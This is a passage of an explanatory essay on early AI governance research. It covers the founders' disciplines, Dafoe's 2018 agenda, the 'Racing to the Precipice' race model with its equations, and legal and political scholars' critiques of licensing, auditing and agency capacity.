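# What lawyers, political scientists and China specialists found missing in early AI governance research

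## Who founded AI governance research, and what they had studied

AI governance means the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, as well as research on them. Research on governing advanced AI, systems far more capable than those in use at the time, took shape in the 2010s at a few institutes, above all the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Between about 2013 and 2022 these groups produced forecasts, mathematical models of competition between AI developers, and proposals for contracts, policies and international agencies. Lawyers, political scientists and specialists on China later objected that much of this work was wrong about the courts, legislatures, government agencies, treaties and foreign states it relied on. Scholars of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make scientific knowledge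 and technology and give them authority, raised other objections.

One explanation for these faults is that philosophers and economists founded the field and brought their habits with them. This can be checked, at least roughly, against what the founders had studied.

### An institute inside a philosophy faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the disciplines its staff came from. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom recalls looking for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work where there was no clear method. For its first few years the institute had only three salaried researchers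 besides Bostrom, its director, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement.

FHI was later led to AI by the idea of existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. Bostrom had written about this risk in 2002, and in a 2003 paper he argued that reducing it should matter more than most other concerns. The argument assumes that outcomes are judged by adding up the value of all lives, whenever they occur. The resources of the universe could support so many future lives that any delay in using them would lose a vast number, but this would still be a small share of the lives that extinction would prevent. On this view, making humanity's survival more likely matters more than speeding up its progress. The argument is an early statement of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

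Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, developed in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Sandberg says that effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, while FHI's researchers learned from them to choose topics by asking where their own work would make the greatest difference compared with what would happen without it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

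AI became central almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that vastly exceed human abilities. While he was working on the book, Bostrom also wrote a mathematical model of a race between AI developers with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. FHI's staff came to think that a technical method for making AI safe might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get companies and states to use it.

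Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, joined in 2017 to run a programme on that problem. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this happened. Dafoe had been interested in AI since student days but planned to work on it only after getting tenure. Dafoe would reassure friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could beat them, and Dafoe wrote to Bostrom.

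The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to its annual reports, GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018. In 2019 it had seven, along with 16 affiliates and collaborators. It grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after a long conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it.

Being part of the philosophy faculty affected whom FHI could hire. Sandberg writes that senior appointments of people from outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". He is partisan here, since he has a grievance against the faculty, but his remark suggests that the faculty's hiring rules, rather than disdain for law, explain the shortage of senior lawyers. Junior places were easier to fill from other disciplines. Doctoral scholarships that FHI launched in 2018 went to students in law, engineering, medicine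 and zoology, among other subjects.

### The training of fifteen early figures

The table below covers fifteen people who had worked on AI governance, or on closely related questions about advanced AI, by about the start of 2019. Most entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a booklet of biographies for a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Dafoe's entry also draws on the 80,000 Hours interview, Carrick Flynn's on Sandberg's history, and Baobao Zhang's on a talk discussed below.

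This section covers people only if they had a clear connection with the field and one of these documents states what they had studied or taught. That rule excludes several central figures, including Ord, Armstrong, Shulman, the economist Robin Hanson, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel, Matthijs Maas and Jeffrey Ding.

| Person | Position around 2019 | Field of study |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director, FHI | Philosophy, with a background in physics, logic, computational neuroscience and AI |
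| Allan Dafoe | Director, GovAI | Political science (doctorate), after starting a doctorate in STS |
| Carrick Flynn | GovAI | Law (Yale) |
| Baobao Zhang | GovAI affiliate | Political science |
| Jade Leung | Head of research and partnerships, GovAI | Geopolitics of AI (doctorate in progress) |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, formerly FHI | Human and social dimensions of science and technology (doctorate in progress) |
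| Katja Grace | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts | Logic, computation and methodology (doctorate in progress); earlier, game theory |
| Shahar Avin | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Philosophy of science (doctorate); physics |
| Haydn Belfield | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Philosophy, politics and economics (first degree) |
| Martina Kunz | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | International environmental treaties (doctorate in progress) |
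| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | Philosophy (doctorate, on infinite ethics) |
| Iason Gabriel | DeepMind | Politics (doctorate); international relations |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto; adviser to OpenAI | Law and economics (fields of her professorships) |
| Jessica Cussins | Future of Life Institute | Public policy (master's); anthropology |
| Jared Brown | US Congressional Research Service; also Future of Life Institute | Public policy (master's) |

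A headcount gives the premise little support. Of the fifteen people, four studied philosophy, or five if Grace's programme in logic and methodology counts. Five studied politics, international relations or geopolitics. Two came from law, and Kunz's doctorate was about treaties. Brown worked as an adviser to members of Congress. The only economics was in Hadfield's professorships and a third of Belfield's first degree. The conference may have attracted a broader crowd than the institutes employed, but none of the people in the table who worked at GovAI was a philosopher. Two were political scientists, one was a lawyer and one was a student of geopolitics. Among the omitted names, Ord and Hanson would strengthen the premise and O'Keefe would weaken it. Ding was the group's China specialist. In 2018 GovAI published Ding's long report on Chinese AI strategy, and Ding ran a weekly newsletter of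 translations from Chinese writing on AI.

The political scientists joined AI governance research after its central question had been fixed. Bostrom, a philosopher, published his papers on existential risk in 2002 and 2003. The race model followed in 2013 and *Superintelligence* in 2014. By the time Dafoe's programme started in 2017, Bostrom and a handful of colleagues had already settled which outcomes mattered most (extinction, permanent loss of potential) and which actors deserved attention (a few leading developers, and the states behind them).

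A degree does not show what its holder was hired to do. According to Bostrom, Flynn arrived with a law degree from Yale and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Flynn's best-known early paper is closer to applied ethics than to legal research. In it, Flynn, Bostrom and Dafoe use the features of a world with superintelligent AI to identify the considerations that policy there should weigh more heavily.

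Dafoe first started a doctorate at Cornell in science and technology studies (STS), which had sounded broad enough for a study of AI and humanity. The department, however, emphasized how societies construct their technologies. Dafoe's master's thesis examined the limits of such construction, in cases including nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the outside world away until American warships arrived. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition restrict what a society can choose, then moved to political science and wrote a doctorate on war and peace between great powers. So the person who gave AI governance its first full research plan knew the STS approach and had partly rejected it. Dafoe's training in political science focused on rivalry between states, which is far from the study of committees, regulators and courts.

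### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe's roughly fifty-page research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), defined the field as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. In this scheme, AI safety covers the technical question of how to build AI, and governance covers the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe names four catastrophic dangers: totalitarian rule that surveillance and autonomous weapons make hard to overthrow; war between great powers; superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values; and a slow loss of things people value, as anyone who protects them falls behind competitors.

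The agenda opens with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push over six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military intelligence. Dafoe asks what the laboratory, governments and everyone else should have ready, and calls governance the problem of preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Two years is a short time to pass a law, and a very short time to negotiate a treaty and set up an agency to enforce it, so a researcher who starts from such an emergency will naturally look first at the laboratory and at heads of government.

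Dafoe sorts the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of planning a city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI may become able to do, how fast, and how hard it will be to make safe, and is like facts about materials, such as the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers inequality, surveillance, public opinion, trade, security and the race between states, and is like the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses. *AI ideal governance* covers the values that institutions should serve and the rules that would keep those institutions stable. It is like the master plan, which shows what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe calls this last cluster the least developed, both in the document and among the people working on AI governance.

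Much of the vocabulary is economic, although Dafoe is not an economist. He describes the dangers as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. In the section on safety, he uses the term "safety production function" for the relation between what developers put in (money, talent, computing power, testing time) and how much safety they get out. If safety reduces performance only slightly, and being slightly ahead of rivals brings little reward, the world can manage without radical new institutions. If safety reduces performance a lot and a small lead brings a large reward, governance becomes much harder. The reasoning is clear and useful, but Dafoe treats each developer as a single party weighing one loss against one benefit, and leaves for later the question of who inside a company or a government does the weighing.

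Economics entered the field more as a style of argument than through people with economics degrees, so the premise about economics holds up better than the table suggests. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe gives a reason why this style spread so well. Economists were already modelling what transformative AI might do to growth and employment, which they could do from assumptions alone. Nearly all the political scientists Dafoe had spoken to thought the subject important, but some branches of their discipline prefer statistics and experiments, and researchers can't run experiments on the future.

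### What the agenda asked of political science and law

Dafoe explicitly asks for help from political scientists. The research cluster on AI politics needs expertise in domestic politics, international relations and national security. Dafoe notes that political scientists and political economists have long studied how to design institutions, and recommends "recruiting them, rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but admits in the same passage that hardly anyone had yet applied those disciplines to AI. In the acknowledgements, Dafoe thanks several established scholars of international relations, including Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager.

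None of the lists of useful expertise in Dafoe's agenda includes law, though the agenda raises legal questions in many places. Dafoe asks what legal tools a state could use to close off or control AI companies, whether firms patent their AI innovations or keep them as trade secrets, and whether countries could enforce a global tax system. He gives one sentence to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, and judges it unlikely to matter for cooperation between great powers because the world lacks a recognised international judiciary. In the interview, he also does not mention law when he lists fields whose researchers could start work at once, including institutional design, public choice (the economic analysis of political decisions), diplomatic history, international relations and forecasting.

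The agenda covers domestic lawmaking even less. It has no heading on legislatures, courts or regulatory agencies. Regulation shares a short section with public opinion, where the main example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress, and Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not significant. Within months, public alarm had nonetheless changed American technology policy and led to a new research agency. The example shows that Dafoe did not think of a government as a single mind that always gets its way, but the section skips the legislative work between public alarm and new policy. Dafoe also worries there that the public might bring about "overly reactive policy and regulation". The slides for a talk he gave, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, list "Fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the political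 challenges from AI. In both places he mostly presents legislation as something that could go wrong, and he seldom considers how researchers might help to write it.

GovAI's output had a similar slant. The ten pieces that GovAI summarised for 2018 include a survey of AI researchers, an assessment of malicious uses, Ding's study of China and a paper on whether new technologies favour attack or defence. None of the ten is mainly about a court, a statute or a regulatory agency. In the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), Leung explains that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". GovAI's topics in 2019, which included export controls and technical standards, were closer to the work of existing institutions.

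Dafoe warned readers that the agenda went beyond his own expertise and invited specialists to write reviews of neglected topics, so it would be unfair to call the document arrogant. But an agenda influences what newcomers study, and a law graduate who read this one in 2018 would have had little help finding the legal questions.

### From questions to proposals

Concrete proposals came soon enough, and each depends on some institution working as its authors expect:

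- Models of AI races yield advice on secrecy, openness and cooperation, and they usually treat each competing state or firm as one decision-maker with one set of goals.
- Promises between AI developers, or from a developer to the public, such as the Windfall Clause (a binding pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits), depend on contract and competition law.
- Plans for national AI laws need a majority in a legislature and then an agency with the staff and powers to carry them out.
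- Designs for a world AI agency, which in Dafoe's agenda range from a body that sets safety standards to one that holds a monopoly on dangerous AI development, need the consent of the states they would restrain.
- Strategies towards China rest on a judgement about what Chinese officials and companies want and are able to do.

Zhang's talk *How social science research can inform AI governance* gives an idea of what the group's own social scientists could add. Zhang names political science, international relations, law, economics and psychology as useful disciplines, and draws mainly on a survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in the summer of 2018 with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Each respondent rated five problems drawn at random from a list of 13, such as data privacy, mass surveillance and AI-assisted cyberattacks. A large majority wanted AI to be carefully managed, and respondents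 on average rated all 13 problems as important. They had low to moderate trust in the organisations that would manage AI. People with degrees in computer science or engineering worried less than others about every problem.

The survey matters for policy proposals because, as Zhang argues, public opinion has shaped policy on climate and immigration and may do the same for AI. A plan that relies on the public trusting technology companies starts at a disadvantage. Zhang also describes working on a submission to the European Commission, whose officials worried about competition in AI but disliked arms-race language and cared a great deal about privacy and human rights. This is ordinary political knowledge, which the team got by reading the Commission's reports and talking to its staff, and could not have got from a model of a race. Zhang says less about law in the talk. The example of legal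 analysis is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI had developed.

Dafoe's later writing widens the field considerably. In a 2020 overview essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Dafoe warns longtermists against looking only at superintelligence. The essay also considers a world of many interacting AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes economies and armies without any single dramatic event. On those views the danger is often structural. For example, nobody in particular is to blame for the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine, and no last-minute fix in a laboratory would have prevented it. Existing social systems and the people who study them then matter much more. *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter by Dafoe that shares its main title with the 2018 agenda, adds that the missing pieces of any given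 problem may be scattered across many disciplines, and defines governance as much more than the acts of governments.

The 2020 essay also contains the best defence of how little the early researchers wrote about institutions. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", and uses nuclear weapons to show why. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee the need for global control. Yet the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the details of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few officials, which no one could have planned for. Dafoe therefore attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research to things other than its findings, chiefly to trained and trusted people who can adapt to the circumstances at the time.

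This defence is persuasive for treaties between rival powers, and it makes the lack of detailed institutional plans in 2018 look more like prudence than ignorance. It also means the field should be judged by whom it recruits, since a field that expects most of its value to come from its people must bring in lawyers and legislative staff before their skills are needed. The defence is less persuasive for proposals that already specify a legal instrument. A company could sign a Windfall Clause today, under current contract law and with its current shareholders, so the proposal needs legal details now, before circumstances become clearer.

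## Race models and the objection from bureaucratic politics

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at FHI, presents a model simple enough to work through by hand, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. It assumes that this AI will be extremely powerful and that a team which neglects safety may cause a disaster. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, an assumption that political scientists who study governments have distrusted since the 1960s.

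### How the model works

Each of the n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Because precautions lower a team's score, a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

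A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ is how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage when capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and a small one when they range from 0 to 10.

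Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but the paper argues that it was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference between them is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which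 gives:

s = µ/(en) if µ < en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, a similar calculation gives:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. They seldom win, so the extra danger seldom matters to them, while a little more speed could make the difference. Averaged over everything the teams' capabilities could be, the probability of disaster is:

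1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters. Call it ∆. To draw level, the runner-up must set its safety ∆ below the leader's, and winning that way is worth s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can afford precautions up to the point where these two are equal, so its safety is ∆/e, again with a maximum of 1. The average probability of disaster is:

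1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, and (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 otherwise.

Suppose that e = 1 and µ = 1, and that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B one of 0.5. With no information, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0, so A wins with a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. A wins again, now with a 60 per cent risk. If each team knows both capabilities, A's lead of 0.3 limits it to a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent.

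A, the most capable team, wins in all three equilibria, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so taking fewer precautions adds danger without changing which team wins. But a team that refused to cut its precautions could lose to one that did.

### Information, enmity and the number of teams

The next table applies the formulas to four races and gives the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams could have.

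| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Two of the results are what most people would expect. The risk falls when capability matters more, because skimping on safety then brings less of an advantage, and it falls when enmity is lower.

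The result on information is more surprising, because ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. With maximum enmity, a race in which teams know everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as one in which they know only their own. With less enmity and a low µ, knowing everyone's capability can be safer, as in the third row. When µ is large, the risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/µⁿ if teams know only their own capability, but only in proportion to 1/µ if they know everyone's. This is because only weak teams gamble when they know just their own capability, so a disaster requires all of them to be weak, whereas if they know everyone's, it is enough that the runner-up is close behind.

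More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is one of the weak, reckless teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little benefit, building trust between nations and groups, and encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest that teams share what they know about capability when enmity and µ are both low and keep it secret when either is higher, although they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

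The percentages deserve little weight because they follow from convenient assumptions, such as evenly spread capabilities. The direction of the effects is more believable. The paper's result concerns knowledge of *capability*, so it is not a case against transparency in general. The model does not cover inspections that let rivals check each other's *precautions*, and those might support an agreement to keep precautions high.

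### One mind per team

Economists and management scholars call the simplification in this model the unitary actor assumption. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on business strategy research, defines it as treating an organisation as one entity with consistent preferences that a single utility function can represent. The assumption goes back at least to Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms, and nearly all the standard models of industrial competition still use it. The main exception is the principal–agent model, in which, for example, a company's owners and its manager want different things.

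A team in the race model has one capability, one safety level and one ranking of outcomes. In an actual AI company, different people make hundreds of decisions about safety, such as how long to test a system, who may copy it and whether a worrying result should delay a launch. The resulting level of precaution may be one that nobody in the company chose or wanted.

The omission also limits the remedies a reader of the paper will think of. Every remedy in it except the choice of technology works on relations between teams. The model cannot represent measures that change what happens inside a team, such as giving a safety department the power to stop a launch, protecting employees who report dangers, or making directors personally liable.

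The difficulty is clearest with mergers. The model treats two merged competitors as a single team with no internal rivalry. But when two laboratories merge, each brings managers with a favourite design and a budget to defend, and some of the old race may continue inside the new organisation.

Graham Allison wrote the classic treatment of this problem in political science, first in a 1969 article on the Cuban Missile Crisis and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing them but chose a naval blockade. Allison explains this choice in three ways.

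The rational actor model treats the United States as one decision-maker comparing its options. Doing nothing would have looked weak, and an air strike might have killed Soviet soldiers and started a war. A blockade showed resolve and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

In the organisational process model, a government is a loose collection of organisations, each following its own routines. Leaders depend on these organisations for information and can choose only among the options the organisations have prepared. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was interested in a small, precise strike on the missiles. The Air Force had planned a much larger attack and would not promise to destroy more than about 90 per cent of them. This was partly because its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so they might be gone before the bombers arrived, although moving them would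 have taken days. In Allison's account, civilian experts re-examined the question in the second week of the crisis and found that a precise strike was more feasible than the Air Force had told the president.

The bureaucratic politics model explains the decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and influence. The military chiefs and the director of the CIA supported an air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued for a blockade, and the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, and the president's close aide, Theodore Sorensen, came to support it. According to Allison, the president cared about who was on each side as well as what they argued.

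Allison was writing about a nuclear crisis, so applying his models to AI developers is only an illustration. Suppose that the head of an AI company wants to know whether a new system is safe to release. A testing team will answer using a standard set of tests and a fixed number of weeks to run them. If those tests miss a danger, the head of the company will not hear about it, however much he or she cares about safety. Meanwhile, the sales department has already promised the system to customers, and the finance department has told investors when to expect it. The race model leaves out this process and treats each team as simply choosing a safety level, s. It also assumes, in two of its three cases, that a team knows its own capability, when the person in charge may know less about it than the engineers do.

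The same applies to states. A sentence such as "the United States will race" combines the positions of a defence ministry, a commerce ministry, intelligence agencies and a legislature, which may disagree. (Specialists on China have said much the same about the claim that China is racing.)

The objection does not show whether the model overstates or understates the danger of races. Routines can protect safety as well as undermine it. A company that always tests for three months may keep doing so under competitive pressure that would lead a perfectly rational team to cut the tests, and a slow ministry may fail to join a race its leaders have announced.

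Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, criticized Allison's approach in 1972. He argued that presidents choose which officials to listen to, and that blaming the bureaucracy excuses the leaders whom voters can hold responsible. His argument is at least as strong for AI companies in which a founder controls most of the shareholder votes.

### The modellers' reply

Armstrong and colleagues list refinements that would make their model more realistic, such as uncertainty about capabilities and different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, but say that the simple version is "enough to gain useful insights". If even perfectly sensible teams that all dislike disaster end up cutting safety, the danger does not depend on anyone being foolish or wicked, and replacing the people in charge will not remove it. Simple models isolate incentives, so they can establish this in a way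 that a detailed history of one company hardly could.

*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), which sets out a formal method for modelling strategic scenarios, gives a more general version of this defence. It describes the uniformity of an actor as "a modeling simplification rather than an empirical claim" and makes it depend on the model's level of detail. A state can be one actor in a model of world politics, but the modeller should split it into ministries or factions when bargaining inside it drives events. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, simplifies for a different reason. It assumes that states are rational and well informed because the case *for* racing already assumes this. The assumption need not be true for this purpose, since the paper only has to show that people who accept it should not want to race.

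A small change to the race model shows how much of the objection this reply can answer. Take two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1 and no information about capability. According to the formula, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. Now suppose the manager who sets each team's precautions would suffer only half as much from a disaster as the team as a whole, perhaps because the manager could move to another job. A disaster is then worth 0.5 to the manager, the same as a rival's success. Rescaling the values so that a disaster is again worth 0 gives a race with e = 1, in which the risk is 50 per cent.

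The model can therefore represent some of what goes on inside an organisation by using a different value for enmity, but enmity then means something different. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust between teams. In this example the two teams are already on tolerable terms and the problem is a manager with too little to lose, so more trust would do little and changing the manager's contract would help more.

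The reply therefore works well when people use the model to explain why a race is dangerous, and less well when they use it to choose a policy. Armstrong and colleagues wanted the model to do both, since they hoped it would help in "planning and regulating" new technologies. Most regulation needs an agency, which is also an organisation with routines and internal disputes.

### What happens to a licence inside an agency

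Licensing is a natural remedy for the problem in the race model. If teams cut safety to get ahead, the government can forbid them to proceed until they have taken enough precautions. In 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, suggested that developers might need a licence to release the most dangerous AI models widely, and perhaps also to build them. Whether this can work depends partly on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions with the staff, money, data and legal powers it has.

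The most thorough study of that question is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford and trained in law, computer science or both. It examines whether the technical methods exist for four tools often proposed for the United States, and whether the executive branch could run each one. It mostly leaves aside whether Congress would pass them.

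| Tool | What it involves | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish or report facts about their AI systems | Some of the facts may be impossible to collect; agencies need experts to check the rest |
| Registration | Developers tell the government what they are building or using | The criteria may not match the risk; large numbers of systems; evasion |
| Licensing | Developers need permission before they build or release a system | No agreed standards for systems with countless uses; frequent updates; heavy demands on staff; may favour large companies |
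| Auditing | Somebody examines a system or company against a standard | Few agreed standards; auditors who depend on the companies they examine |

A licensing office first needs a standard. Car regulators can imitate common accidents in a crash test because they know what cars are for. A general-purpose AI model has no particular task, and its builders do not know everything that people will do with it. Developers also update their models often, so the office must decide which changes are large enough to require a new application. Agreeing on standards takes a long time even for much simpler technologies. American work on making fingerprint scanners compatible was under way by 1993, but the government did not take all ten fingerprints at every airport and visa office until 2008.

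It must then find staff. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI went to work for government. The US Department of Justice had one attorney listed under its programme for protecting civil rights from AI, and was asking for 24 full-time posts. Capacity can grow, as it has at the Food and Drug Administration, which has licensed medical devices that use AI since 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. The agency added AI to its existing system for devices with a known medical purpose, and it is still working out how to treat devices that change after approval.

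A separate problem is that companies know much more about their models than the government does. An office that relies on what applicants choose to report is unlikely to discover what they leave out. Guha and colleagues see this gap as a basic obstacle to regulation, so they prefer to start with tools that would reduce it.

Deciding which agency should do the work is a matter of bureaucratic politics. At least eight American agencies already have some authority over AI, in fields such as medicine, finance and employment. A new agency for all AI would have to take over some of that authority or duplicate it. The new agency would know little about medicine or banking, and might hire away the few AI experts at existing agencies. Guha and colleagues advise against creating such an agency. But an existing agency may be wary of new duties. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers,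 once tried to restrict advertising to children, and Congress responded by letting its funding lapse.

An agency that lacks staff can buy help from outside, but procurement has its own difficulties. Auditors' findings are less reliable when the auditors depend on the company they are examining. In trials that randomly assigned environmental auditors to different arrangements, the auditors reported more truthfully when government funding paid for the audit than when the inspected company did. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Guha and colleagues say that the company appears to have restricted what the auditors examined, and that anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions for its own audit and lobbied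 for the New York City law that requires employers to have such software audited.

The last difficulty is enforcement. Even trained officials looking at the same thing disagree. In one experiment, health inspectors who saw identical conditions in a restaurant differed 60 per cent of the time on whether to record a major violation. Software crosses borders more easily than machinery does, and companies have redesigned products to escape export controls. An agency may also hesitate to withdraw a licence from a company whose product millions of people use. (Its legal powers, and what the courts will let it do with them, are a further matter.)

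Defenders of licensing can answer that a scheme for the few companies with the most powerful models would have only a handful of applicants and would not need a staff the size of the Food and Drug Administration's. Guha and colleagues doubt that the group would stay small, because better methods let smaller models match the performance of earlier large ones. Whether it stays small depends on what the licence is for. If the licence targets whichever models are most capable at the time, the threshold can rise and keep the number of applicants low, but if it targets a fixed level of dangerous ability, more and more developers will reach that level and the office will fall behind.

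The article is less convincing on whether AI adds to the danger from biological weapons. It shows that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those that chatbots gave to students in a 2023 exercise, but this is of little use for judging current models. The more general advice, to ask whether a law on laboratories or DNA suppliers would reduce the danger more, still holds.

Guha and colleagues are more hopeful about two tools. Under the first, developers and users would report accidents and other harmful events to the government, as airlines and makers of medical devices already do. This requires relatively few staff, and it would show regulators where the problems are before they write detailed rules. The second is auditing by private firms under public supervision, which would spare the government from examining every system itself. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,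 which Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The board sets standards for auditors of company accounts and inspects their work, and research has found that audits improved as a result. Still, in 2022 it expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it inspected. The board is also large, and that year it inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed over 800 of their audits. It oversees a profession with a century of practice, while AI auditing is only beginning.

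A regulator that followed this advice could start work sooner than a licensing office, which would take months or years to set up, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary of the article. But accident reports arrive after the harm, so they suit biased hiring software and faulty medical devices better than the scenario in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the first accident may be too catastrophic to recover from. The race model's reason for acting before release is compatible with Guha and colleagues' finding that doing so is hard for existing agencies.

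### Too few experts, or too much deference to them

Many people would respond to these problems by hiring more computer scientists. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for this in *Position*, a paper for machine learning researchers. They compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods available at the time, and found that governments often required things that nobody knew how to do.

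The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders had no way to check whether somebody was training a large model. Chips that count or limit their own operations might help, but were only a proposal. The Act also requires developers of the largest models to test them for serious risks, but for many risks no test existed. Several official texts call for fairness or privacy without a technical definition of fairness or a reliable way to stop language models from revealing personal data.

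Reuel and colleagues want more research on these problems and more technical experts inside government. These experts would help decide which risks deserve attention, turn general aims into specific requirements and check whether companies comply. They also say that governing AI involves choices about values, and call for cooperation with people who know law, politics and society.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, sees the opposite danger. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he argues that American officials leave too much of AI policy to technologists. Of the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, defended a plan for an AI agency by saying that legislators lacked the knowledge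 to write the rules themselves.

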